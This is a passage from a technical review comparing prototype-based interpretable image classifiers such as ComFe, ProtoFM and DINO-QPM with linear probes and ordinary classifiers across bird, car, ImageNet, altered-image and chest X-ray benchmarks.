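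Similar species can share most of their features. For example, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, and the one that distinguishes Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak.

Using a ViT-B with registers, DINO-QPM scored 88.3% on CUB and 94.0% on Cars. A smaller version with 40 features, four per class, scored the same. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained their own linear probe, which scored 87.9% on CUB and 91.7% on Cars. DINO-QPM effectively tied with this probe on CUB, where it led by 0.4 points, and beat it by 2.3 points on Cars. Compared with the probe of Oquab and colleagues, DINO-QPM would trail by 1.3 points on CUB and lead by 5.8 points on Cars.

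On CUB, DINO-QPM is also 10.2 points more accurate than the unrestricted model from its first stage, which scored 78.1%. This gain can't be attributed solely to limiting each class to five features, because the last stage also adds 50 more passes over the data and new penalties, one of which pushes the features towards zero over most of the image. Accuracy rose substantially as Zimmermann and colleagues increased that penalty, which wasn't used to train the unrestricted model.

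### Is a linear probe a fair rival?

Different teams report different linear-probe scores, although a linear probe is easy to reproduce in principle. For ViT-B on CUB, Oquab and colleagues report 89.6% and Zimmermann and colleagues 87.9%. On Cars, Oquab and colleagues have the lower score, 88.2% against 91.7%. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute their lower figures to the richer inputs that Oquab and colleagues allowed, which could include four layers of the backbone and averaged patches. But Oquab and colleagues describe searching over those inputs for ImageNet, and for CUB and Cars they fitted a logistic regression to precomputed features. Richer inputs also can't explain why the simpler probe of Zimmermann and colleagues scored higher on Cars. The use of registers or the training settings may explain the differences.

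The differences in probe accuracy are large enough to change the conclusions. Against the 91.7% probe, ComFe's lead on Cars with ViT-B shrinks from 4.4 points to 0.9, and ProtoFM's shrinks from 4.2 to 0.7, which is within the range of chance. On ImageNet, however, *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 82.45% for a linear probe on ViT-B, about two points below the original figure, which would raise ComFe's lead from 1.1 points to 3.2.

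A linear probe is a much simpler model than ComFe. On CUB with ViT-S, the probe needs about 77,000 weights to turn a vector of 384 numbers into 200 class scores. ComFe trains 8 million parameters on the same backbone, over 100 times as many, and 57 million on ViT-L. A linear probe also usually takes the class token as input, while ComFe uses only the patch tokens.

Parameter count explains little of the advantage on Cars. ProtoFM has 25 times fewer parameters than ComFe on a backbone of the same size, and its accuracy on Cars is only 0.2 points lower. When Mannix and colleagues cut ComFe's decoder from two layers to one, accuracy on Cars with ViT-S fell from 91.1% to 90.3%, still 8.7 points above the probe.

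Using the patches seems to matter more. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) trained many heads on frozen backbones, including several unconstrained ones on DINOv2's ViT-B. The table compares these with the prototype heads and DINO-QPM.

| Head on a frozen ViT-B | Input | CUB | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Oquab and colleagues | precomputed features | 89.6 | 88.2 |
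| Linear probe, Wang and Zhang | class token | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| Linear probe, Zimmermann and colleagues | class token | 87.9 | 91.7 |
| Linear layer on averaged patches, Wang and Zhang | patches | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Small transformer, Wang and Zhang | patches | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| Larger transformer, Wang and Zhang | patches | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| Unrestricted first stage of DINO-QPM | patches, with registers | 78.1 | 92.9 |
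| ComFe | patches | 88.3 | 92.6 |
| ProtoFM | patches, with registers | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| DINO-QPM | patches, with registers | 88.3 | 94.0 |

*Accuracies in percent.*

The larger transformer has no prototypes, but like ComFe it does better on cars and worse on birds, by 2.3 and 2.2 points respectively compared with the class-token probe from the same experiment. The unrestricted first stage of DINO-QPM is also 1.2 points better than its own probe on cars and 9.8 points worse on birds. ComFe's results on cars and birds therefore probably have more to do with reading patches instead of the class token than with prototypes. DINOv2's class token seems to summarize a bird's species unusually well and a car's model less completely.

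A fair comparison would therefore use an unconstrained decoder that takes the same patches as input and has as many parameters as the prototype head. The larger transformer is the closest match. ComFe scores 1.0 point higher on CUB, which is effectively a tie, and 2.8 points higher on Cars, so this comparison shows no loss of accuracy from its prototypes. But the transformer is much smaller than ComFe's head, with about 3 million parameters in its ImageNet version, and Wang and Zhang trained all their heads with the same settings. A transformer as large as ComFe's head, with its own tuning, might well match or exceed ComFe's accuracy.

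Attention heads offer another suitable rival. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes a simple one that learns several query vectors u_j. For each query it computes

a_j = softmax(Xᵀ u_j), y_j = W_j X a_j

where X holds the patch vectors as columns, a_j says how much weight each patch gets, and W_j is a learned matrix. A linear layer then classifies the image from the outputs y_j. Like a prototype head, this one compares every patch with a learned vector. The difference is in what it passes on. A prototype head passes on how well the best patch matched, which is one number per prototype, while the attention head passes on a mixture of the patches' contents. Comparing the two with equally many learned vectors would isolate much of what the prototype constraint takes away. The attention head consistently beat linear probes across several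 benchmarks and kinds of pretraining, so it would also be a harder rival to beat.

ComFe can also be compared with an ordinary classifier whose backbone is fine-tuned. Oquab and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-g on ImageNet, and its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 88.5% with 224-pixel images and from 86.7% to 88.9% with 448-pixel images. They reused settings from earlier work without adjusting them, so higher accuracy was probably possible. If ViT-L also gained 2.0 points, it would reach 88.3%, and ComFe would trail it by 1.6 points instead of leading by 0.4.

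Unlike the comparison with an equal-sized decoder, the comparison with a fine-tuned network measures the combined accuracy loss from freezing the backbone and adding prototypes. Fine-tuning also helps explain why ComFe can outperform its baseline on ImageNet when InfoDisent and ProtoQuant do not outperform theirs. Those two were compared with complete networks trained on ImageNet's labels, whereas ComFe was compared with a single linear layer on a backbone trained without those labels.

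Foundation models have also narrowed the gap to the best models. On CUB, ComFe scored 90.0%, which is 3.1 points behind HERBS, while ProtoQuant was 5.5 points behind. On ImageNet, ComFe scored 87.2%, 3.9 points below the 91.1% that Oquab and colleagues cite as the best result at the time. On Cars, a linear probe on the largest OpenCLIP model scored 96.1%, 1.3 points above *Beyond Frequency*. ComFe scored 94.5%, 1.6 points below that probe, and ProtoQuant scored 92.6%, 3.5 points below it.

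### How much of the constraint survives

As in many earlier prototype networks, a patch vector in these models can contain information about the whole image. The prototypes also need not match any real patch.

Mannix and colleagues give an example of patch vectors that reflect their surroundings. They grouped the patch vectors of two food photographs, one of churros and one of a burger, each on a white plate. The plates looked alike but fell into different groups because each plate's vectors also reflected the food on it. With some random starting points, ComFe learned to recognize dishes from such background patches and still classified well. A heat map would then highlight the plate without showing that the evidence came from the burger.

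Zimmermann and colleagues found signs that accuracy depends on how much global information the patch vectors carry. As a rough indicator, they measured the cosine similarity between the average patch vector and the class token, which was 0.44 for ViT-B with registers and only 0.02 for ViT-L with registers. DINO-QPM scored 88.3% on CUB with ViT-B but 86.5% with the larger ViT-L, and they suggest that the missing global information is the reason. Four backbones are too few to establish this, and ViT-S reached only 83.4% despite a similarity of 0.43.

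ComFe loosens the constraint further, because its decoder reads the entire grid before it produces an image prototype. The prototype for the wings can therefore include what the decoder learned from the head. Mannix and colleagues also observed that ComFe uses only one class prototype for most bird species. In that case, ignoring the background prototypes and some smoothing, the probability that image prototype p belongs to class c is

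softmax over c of ( p · k_c / 0.02 )

where k_c is the class prototype and both vectors have length 1. This is a linear classifier whose weight vectors all have the same length. ComFe's accuracy on birds is thus close to what one would expect from an unconstrained decoder followed by an ordinary linear layer, and says little about whether a sum of local comparisons would do as well.

Neither ComFe nor ProtoFM uses projection. Both display a prototype by showing the training examples nearest to it, which may lie some distance away. Turbé and colleagues defend this choice with research on human memory. Some theories hold that people represent a concept by an abstract average and others that they remember several examples, and tying a prototype to a single patch fits neither account. ProtoQuant lost at most one point of accuracy when it rounded patches to a large set of prototypes, so projection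 might reduce the accuracy of ComFe and ProtoFM only slightly, but their published results don't include any such loss.

Some evidence suggests that the highlighted regions still affect ComFe's output. Mannix and colleagues removed parts of several pet photographs. ComFe's output barely changed when they removed regions it had marked as unimportant, but it detected no class when they removed the important ones. These examples were selected, but they show that the marked region can be enough without the rest of the picture.

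ProtoFM keeps more of the original design than ComFe does. It has no decoder, adds up similarities with positive weights, and needs far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet's 2,000. It also loses the most accuracy on birds, 3.3 points against the published probe or 1.6 against the one from Zimmermann and colleagues. The constraint may be lowering accuracy, but ProtoFM's smaller head could also be responsible.

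Turbé and colleagues checked what the model's bird prototypes represent by having people look at 50 matching images for each. On average, 86% of the images for a prototype showed the same thing, often a breast or a beak. One prototype responded mostly to people in the photographs, and another to printed text such as the photographer's signature.

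## Whether the gap widens on harder tasks

ComFe is less accurate than a linear probe on 200 bird species but more accurate on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a larger and more varied task doesn't always widen the accuracy gap. A task can also be hard because nobody tuned the network for that dataset, or because the test photographs look different from the training ones. Medical images can be hard for both reasons.

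### Dogs, pets and flowers

Researchers developed most prototype networks on a few datasets. Mannix and colleagues observe that in most papers in the field, researchers test only on CUB, Cars and Pets and tune their settings for each dataset. Carretero and colleagues list results for eight earlier networks on Pets, Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers, and many of those results are poor.

| Model | Pets (37 classes) | Gap | Dogs (120 classes) | Gap | Flowers (102 classes) | Gap |
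|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny | 91.0 | – | 85.3 | – | 95.6 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 80.9 | −10.1 | 77.4 | −7.9 | 92.1 | −3.5 |
| ProtoTree | 75.0 | −16.0 | 58.9 | −26.4 | 17.5 | −78.1 |
| ProtoPShare | 81.2 | −9.8 | 74.1 | −11.2 | 90.3 | −5.3 |
| TesNet | 88.7 | −2.3 | 80.7 | −4.6 | 83.4 | −12.2 |
| ProtoPool | 80.8 | −10.2 | 71.7 | −13.6 | 92.7 | −2.9 |
| PIP-Net | 92.0 | +1.0 | 80.8 | −4.5 | 91.8 | −3.8 |
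| MCPNet (2024) | 91.3 | +0.3 | 76.5 | −8.8 | 94.7 | −0.9 |
| LucidPPN | 92.1 | +1.1 | 79.5 | −5.8 | 95.0 | −0.6 |
| OPAL | 92.8 | +1.8 | 86.9 | +1.6 | 96.1 | +0.5 |

*Accuracies in percent, gaps in percentage points.*

The seven earlier networks other than ProtoTree trail the ordinary classifier by an average of 4.3 points on pets, 8.1 on dogs and 4.2 on flowers, but by only 2.3 on birds. On cars, they lead by an average of 0.3 points.

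These datasets aren't harder in the usual sense. The ordinary classifier is about as accurate on dogs as on birds (84.2%), and much more accurate on pets and flowers. All three datasets also have fewer classes than CUB. The larger losses must therefore come from something other than the number of classes or how similar they are.

The networks' results vary erratically across datasets. TesNet is the most accurate of the five oldest networks on pets and dogs, but it is 8.7 points behind ProtoPNet on flowers. ProtoPool has the highest score of the eight networks on birds and the second lowest on dogs. This pattern fits networks whose settings happen to suit one dataset and not another. A limit on what prototypes can express is a less likely explanation, because it should affect similar networks in similar ways.

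ProtoTree's 17.5% accuracy on flowers looks like failed training. Guessing would give about 1%, so the tree learned something, but far less than any other network. Its score varied by only half a point between runs, which rules out a single unlucky start. Carretero and colleagues note the same problem in the LucidPPN experiments, where ProtoTree's published code did not converge on either dogs or flowers. Flowers has only ten official training photographs per class, a third as many as CUB, so settings chosen for birds could easily fail on it.

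Pretraining is another likely cause. ProtoTree and ProtoPool, which started from iNaturalist weights to get their bird scores, are the two worst networks on dogs, and Willard and colleagues also got poor results on dogs with what was apparently an iNaturalist backbone. This is a guess, because Carretero and colleagues don't list the weights that the competing networks used on each dataset.

ImageNet pretraining gives every network an unusual advantage on dogs. The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include the same breeds, so an ImageNet backbone has already been trained to classify them, probably on many of the test photographs. A network that changes its backbone a lot can lose some of that training. Janusz and colleagues list an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny at 92.0% on dogs, 6.7 points above the baseline in the OPAL comparison. PIP-Net scores 11.2 points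 below that figure, whereas its gap on birds is 4.1 points. Part of the gap on dogs may therefore reflect how well each method preserves its pretraining.

The original ProtoPNet design, with its original kind of training, still loses more accuracy on dogs than on birds when the baselines are better matched. In the comparison by Struski and colleagues, its accuracy losses with ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 were more than twice as large on full dog photographs as on full bird photographs.

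The gap does not widen on harder tasks for newer prototype networks. ProtoQuant, which keeps its backbone frozen, trails the ordinary classifier on dogs by 1.0 point with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, and ties with it when both use DeiT-Small. On average, it trails by 0.6 points on dogs and 0.9 on birds. On flowers, it leads by 2.6 points with ResNet-50, ties with ConvNeXt-Tiny and trails by 1.4 with DeiT-Small. ProtoPFormer, which retrains its backbone, scores 90.0% on dogs, against 89.8% for the ordinary DeiT-Small.

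OPAL's ablation gives more direct evidence, because it applies the same restriction to every dataset. In tests by Carretero and colleagues, the version with only the added layer and max pooling trailed the ordinary classifier by 14.3 points on cars, 7.1 on birds and 1.4 on flowers, but beat it by 0.6 points on pets and 1.2 on dogs.

Identifying a dog's breed seems to require little evidence from separate parts. Without competition between prototypes, OPAL's five prototypes for a breed matched best at only about 1.3 different positions in the photograph on average. This version was still the most accurate on dogs, at 87.2%, so a single patch vector apparently contains nearly everything needed to name the breed. But the explanation is worse, because five prototypes that match the same spot don't show five different pieces of evidence.

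The poor results of the older networks on dogs, pets and flowers thus reflect training and pretraining more than the use of prototypes. They still matter to anyone who wants to use one of those networks on a new dataset, because its published accuracy on birds is a poor guide to how the original code will perform there. The accuracy gap may be several times larger than on birds until someone retunes the settings.

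### More classes and more varied images

A few methods have results on both CUB and ImageNet with the same backbone and an ordinary classifier for comparison.

Because baseline accuracy differs between the datasets, the table also gives the change in the number of errors:

change in errors = −gap / (100 − accuracy of the ordinary classifier)

A 2-point loss in accuracy increases errors by 10% if the ordinary classifier is 80% accurate and by 20% if it is 90% accurate.

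| Method | Backbone | Gap on CUB | Gap on ImageNet | Change in errors, CUB | Change in errors, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | +1.4 | −0.6 | −9% | +3% |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | −2.0 | −3.0 | +13% | +16% |
| InfoDisent | ResNet-34 | +1.1 | −9.2 | −6% | +34% |
| InfoDisent | ResNet-50 | −1.5 | −13.1 | +10% | +68% |
| ComFe | DINOv2 ViT-S | −0.5 | +1.9 | +4% | −10% |
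| ComFe | DINOv2 ViT-B | −1.3 | +1.1 | +13% | −7% |
| ComFe | DINOv2 ViT-L | −1.3 | +0.4 | +14% | −3% |

*Gaps in percentage points. ComFe's baseline is a linear probe.*

The gap widens for some methods and reverses for others. Two standard errors of the difference between a CUB gap and an ImageNet gap come to about 1.5 points, so ProtoQuant's extra loss of 1.0 point on ImageNet could be chance. Its errors also increase by nearly the same proportion on both datasets. OPAL's change of 2.0 points exceeds the 1.5-point margin, and InfoDisent's changes of 10 and 12 points far exceed it.

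Even if InfoDisent's ResNet-50 started from PyTorch's older weights, it would lose far more accuracy on ImageNet than on birds. But the size of the loss seems to depend on the backbone as much as on the dataset. Janusz and colleagues list InfoDisent 4.3 points behind an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds, but 1.3 points behind the much larger ConvNeXt-Large on ImageNet. Someone who tested only ConvNeXt backbones might conclude that the gap shrinks on ImageNet.

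ComFe is slightly less accurate than its baseline on the bird dataset but more accurate on ImageNet at all three sizes. The gap might change differently between the two datasets if the baseline used the patches, as ComFe does, instead of the class token.

Two of the other datasets used to test ComFe allow a cleaner test of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain 60,000 tiny photographs of everyday things, but one has ten classes and the other has 100. Mannix and colleagues report the following scores:

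| Backbone | CIFAR-10: ComFe / probe | Gap | CIFAR-100: ComFe / probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 98.3 / 97.7 | +0.6 | 89.2 / 87.5 | +1.7 |
| ViT-B | 99.1 / 98.7 | +0.4 | 92.2 / 91.3 | +0.9 |
| ViT-L | 99.4 / 99.3 | +0.1 | 93.6 / 93.4 | +0.2 |

*Accuracies in percent, gaps in percentage points.*

ComFe is more accurate than the probe on both CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. Its lead in percentage points is larger on CIFAR-100 at every model size, but smaller in proportion to the probe's errors. With ViT-S, ComFe makes 26% fewer errors than the probe on CIFAR-10 and 14% fewer on CIFAR-100. On Food-101, a dataset of 101 dishes whose appearance varies a great deal, ComFe leads by 3.0 points with ViT-S, 1.4 with ViT-B and 0.3 with ViT-L.

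OPAL has results on a wider range of tasks, all with ConvNeXt-Tiny and the same training recipe. Besides ImageNet and the fine-grained datasets, Carretero and colleagues tested it on three others:

- On Caltech-101, which has 101 categories of objects, OPAL scored 97.2% against 96.9% for the ordinary classifier.
- On the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 47 kinds of texture such as striped or bubbly, it scored 76.0% against 73.2%.
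- On SUN-397, which has 397 kinds of scene, it scored 62.6% against 60.3%.

SUN-397 is the hardest of OPAL's nine datasets for the ordinary classifier, yet the prototype network leads there by 2.3 points. Its leads are smallest on Caltech-101 and Flowers, where there is little room for improvement. Its 2.8-point lead on textures is surprising, because a striped surface has no distinctive parts like a beak or a headlight. However, that lead is barely two standard errors, because the test set has only 1,880 images.

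ImageNet is the only one of the nine datasets where OPAL is less accurate than the ordinary classifier. It is also by far the largest, so 30 passes over it give the ordinary classifier over 200 times as many training steps as 30 passes over CUB. OPAL's leads on the other datasets may come partly from baselines that needed more or better training, which would help explain why it has no lead on ImageNet. If so, the change from +1.4 points on CUB to −0.6 on ImageNet is only weak evidence about how the number of classes or the variety of the images affects the gap.

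Huang and colleagues tested three prototype networks on PartImageNet, which has 24,095 photographs from 158 of ImageNet's categories and labels for 41 kinds of object part. The dataset is more varied than CUB but not much larger. They did not train an ordinary classifier on it, so we can't use their results to measure the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model with the same backbone. The results can still show whether improvements made for birds carry over to other objects.

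| Backbone | ProtoPNet | TesNet | Huang and colleagues' network | Its lead over ProtoPNet | The same lead on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 85.2 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| VGG-19 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.6 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

*Accuracy on PartImageNet in percent, leads in percentage points.*

The order of the three networks is the same as on birds, and the lead over ProtoPNet is about as large. On PartImageNet, the lead is 6.5 points with ResNet-152 and 5.4 points with DenseNet-161, the other two backbones that Huang and colleagues tried. Unlike in the dog and flower results, one team trained all three networks, so inconsistent settings are less likely. The PartImageNet results also suggest that the gains from better prototype heads don't depend on all classes having the same body plan.

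### Altered photographs

Researchers have built several test sets to evaluate ImageNet classifiers on images that differ from their training data. ImageNet-V2 imitates the original collection but contains harder examples. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that ResNet models often misclassify. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of the categories.

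Mannix and colleagues compared ComFe with a linear probe on all four.

| Test set | ViT-S: ComFe / probe | Gap | ViT-B: ComFe / probe | Gap | ViT-L: ComFe / probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 73.4 / 70.9 | +2.5 | 77.3 / 75.1 | +2.2 | 78.7 / 78.0 | +0.7 |
| Sketch | 45.3 / 41.2 | +4.1 | 54.8 / 50.6 | +4.2 | 59.5 / 59.3 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 42.1 / 37.5 | +4.6 | 51.9 / 47.3 | +4.6 | 58.8 / 57.9 | +0.9 |
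| ImageNet-A | 26.4 / 18.9 | +7.5 | 43.2 / 37.3 | +5.9 | 55.0 / 52.0 | +3.0 |

*Accuracies in percent, gaps in percentage points.*

ComFe leads in all 12 comparisons. Its leads with ViT-S and ViT-B are larger than the 1.9 and 1.1 points on the ordinary ImageNet test. With ViT-L, most of the advantage disappears. The leads of 0.7 points on ImageNet-V2 and 0.2 on Sketch could be due to chance, but the 3.0-point lead on ImageNet-A could not.

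Mannix and colleagues conclude that ComFe is more robust than the linear probe. The raw scores on the four altered image sets support this, but the probe makes many more errors on those sets than on ImageNet, which leaves more room for ComFe to lead. With ViT-S, ComFe makes 10% fewer errors than the probe on ImageNet and 7% to 9% fewer on the altered sets, so its relative advantage is about the same on difficult images as on ordinary ones.

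The probes themselves provide another check. Moving from ViT-S to ViT-B raises the probe's accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet and by 18.4 on ImageNet-A. If ComFe's 1.9-point improvement on ImageNet brought a proportional benefit, its lead on ImageNet-A would be

1.9 × 18.4 / 3.4 = 10.3 points

The actual lead is 7.5 points. The same calculation predicts leads of 2.3 points on ImageNet-V2 (actual 2.5), 5.3 on Sketch (actual 4.1) and 5.5 on ImageNet-R (actual 4.6). ComFe's results on altered images are roughly as expected for any head that does better on ImageNet, so they don't show that comparing images with prototypes gives extra protection.

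On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, Mannix and colleagues let the models choose among all 1,000 categories, although the correct answer is always one of 200. When they restrict ComFe to those 200, its accuracy rises by 14 to 19 points. With ViT-S it reaches 57.7% on ImageNet-R and 42.6% on ImageNet-A. They don't report restricted scores for the probe, so part of ComFe's lead may come from choosing one of the 800 absent categories less often.

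ComFe's background prototypes, which let it mark regions as uninformative, explain a small part of the lead. When Mannix and colleagues removed them from the ViT-S model, accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.0% on ImageNet-A and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the other three sets, but ComFe still led the probe on all four. They also cite earlier work in which using the patch vectors as well as the class token made vision transformers more robust. An unconstrained head that also used the patch vectors might do as well as ComFe.

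### Alterations aimed at the prototypes

The spatial misalignment benchmark, which alters pixels outside the regions that prototypes highlight, is a harsher test. Janusz and colleagues list accuracy on CUB before and after the alterations:

| Model | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.4 | 68.2 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 81.6 | 75.8 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 80.8 | 76.0 | 4.8 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.9 | 86.2 | 1.7 |
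| InfoDisent, transformer | 83.7 | 67.2 | 16.5 |
| ProtoViT | 85.4 | 82.8 | 2.6 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 85.2 | 84.9 | 0.3 |

*Accuracies in percent, drops in percentage points. The table omits ProtoTree, whose listed accuracies are identical to ProtoPNet's and may be a copying error.*

The ranking changes considerably under attack. InfoDisent is 7.3 points more accurate than ProtoPNet on clean photographs but 1.0 point less accurate under attack, and TesNet's slight lead over ProtoPool disappears. Accuracy on clean photographs doesn't predict which of these networks will keep most of their accuracy under attack.

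The comparison includes no ordinary classifier, so the drops don't measure the gap between one and a prototype network. An ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny might lose more or less than ProtoQuant's 1.7 points. Janusz and colleagues credit ProtoQuant's stability partly to its frozen backbone, which they think already filters out background noise. If so, an ordinary head on the same frozen backbone should be stable too, and testing one would show how much the prototypes contribute.

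Adding that baseline is hard because the benchmark's alterations are designed to disturb a prototype's match, and an ordinary classifier has no prototypes. Testing both heads on the same altered photographs would favor the ordinary classifier, since the alterations target the prototype network. A fairer test would use a separate attack against each head's prediction and allow both attacks to change the same pixels by the same amount.

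### Medical images

Chest X-rays differ from the photographs on which researchers developed prototype networks. They all show the same anatomy, and the sign of a disease may be a faint patch with no clear edge. However, X-ray tasks usually have few classes, so they are difficult in a different way from ImageNet, which has many.

Turbé and colleagues tested ProtoFM on the RSNA pneumonia dataset, where the task is to decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. They used a frozen RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. ProtoFM reached an AUROC of 86.1, compared with 88.4 for a linear probe on RAD-DINO. AUROC is the probability, here in percent, that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 50.

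The prototype network therefore ranks 13.9% of such pairs wrongly, about 20% more than the probe's 11.6%. On birds, ProtoFM makes 32% more errors than the published linear probe, and on cars it makes 36% fewer. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because ranking a pair wrongly is a different kind of error from misclassifying a photograph. Even so, the increase in errors on X-rays falls within ProtoFM's range on ordinary photographs.

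Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues (2024) write in *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* that Gen-ProtoPNet, a variant of ProtoPNet, identified Covid-19 in X-rays with 87.27% accuracy, compared with 88.54% for its baseline. They describe the two accuracies as similar and say that Gen-ProtoPNet did better on this task than the original ProtoPNet.

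The difference of 1.27 points is about as large as many of the gaps on birds. How much weight it deserves depends on the size of the test set, which Sierra-Botero and colleagues don't report. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference would exceed two standard errors only if the test set had more than about 5,300 images. With 1,000 images, two standard errors would be 2.9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.
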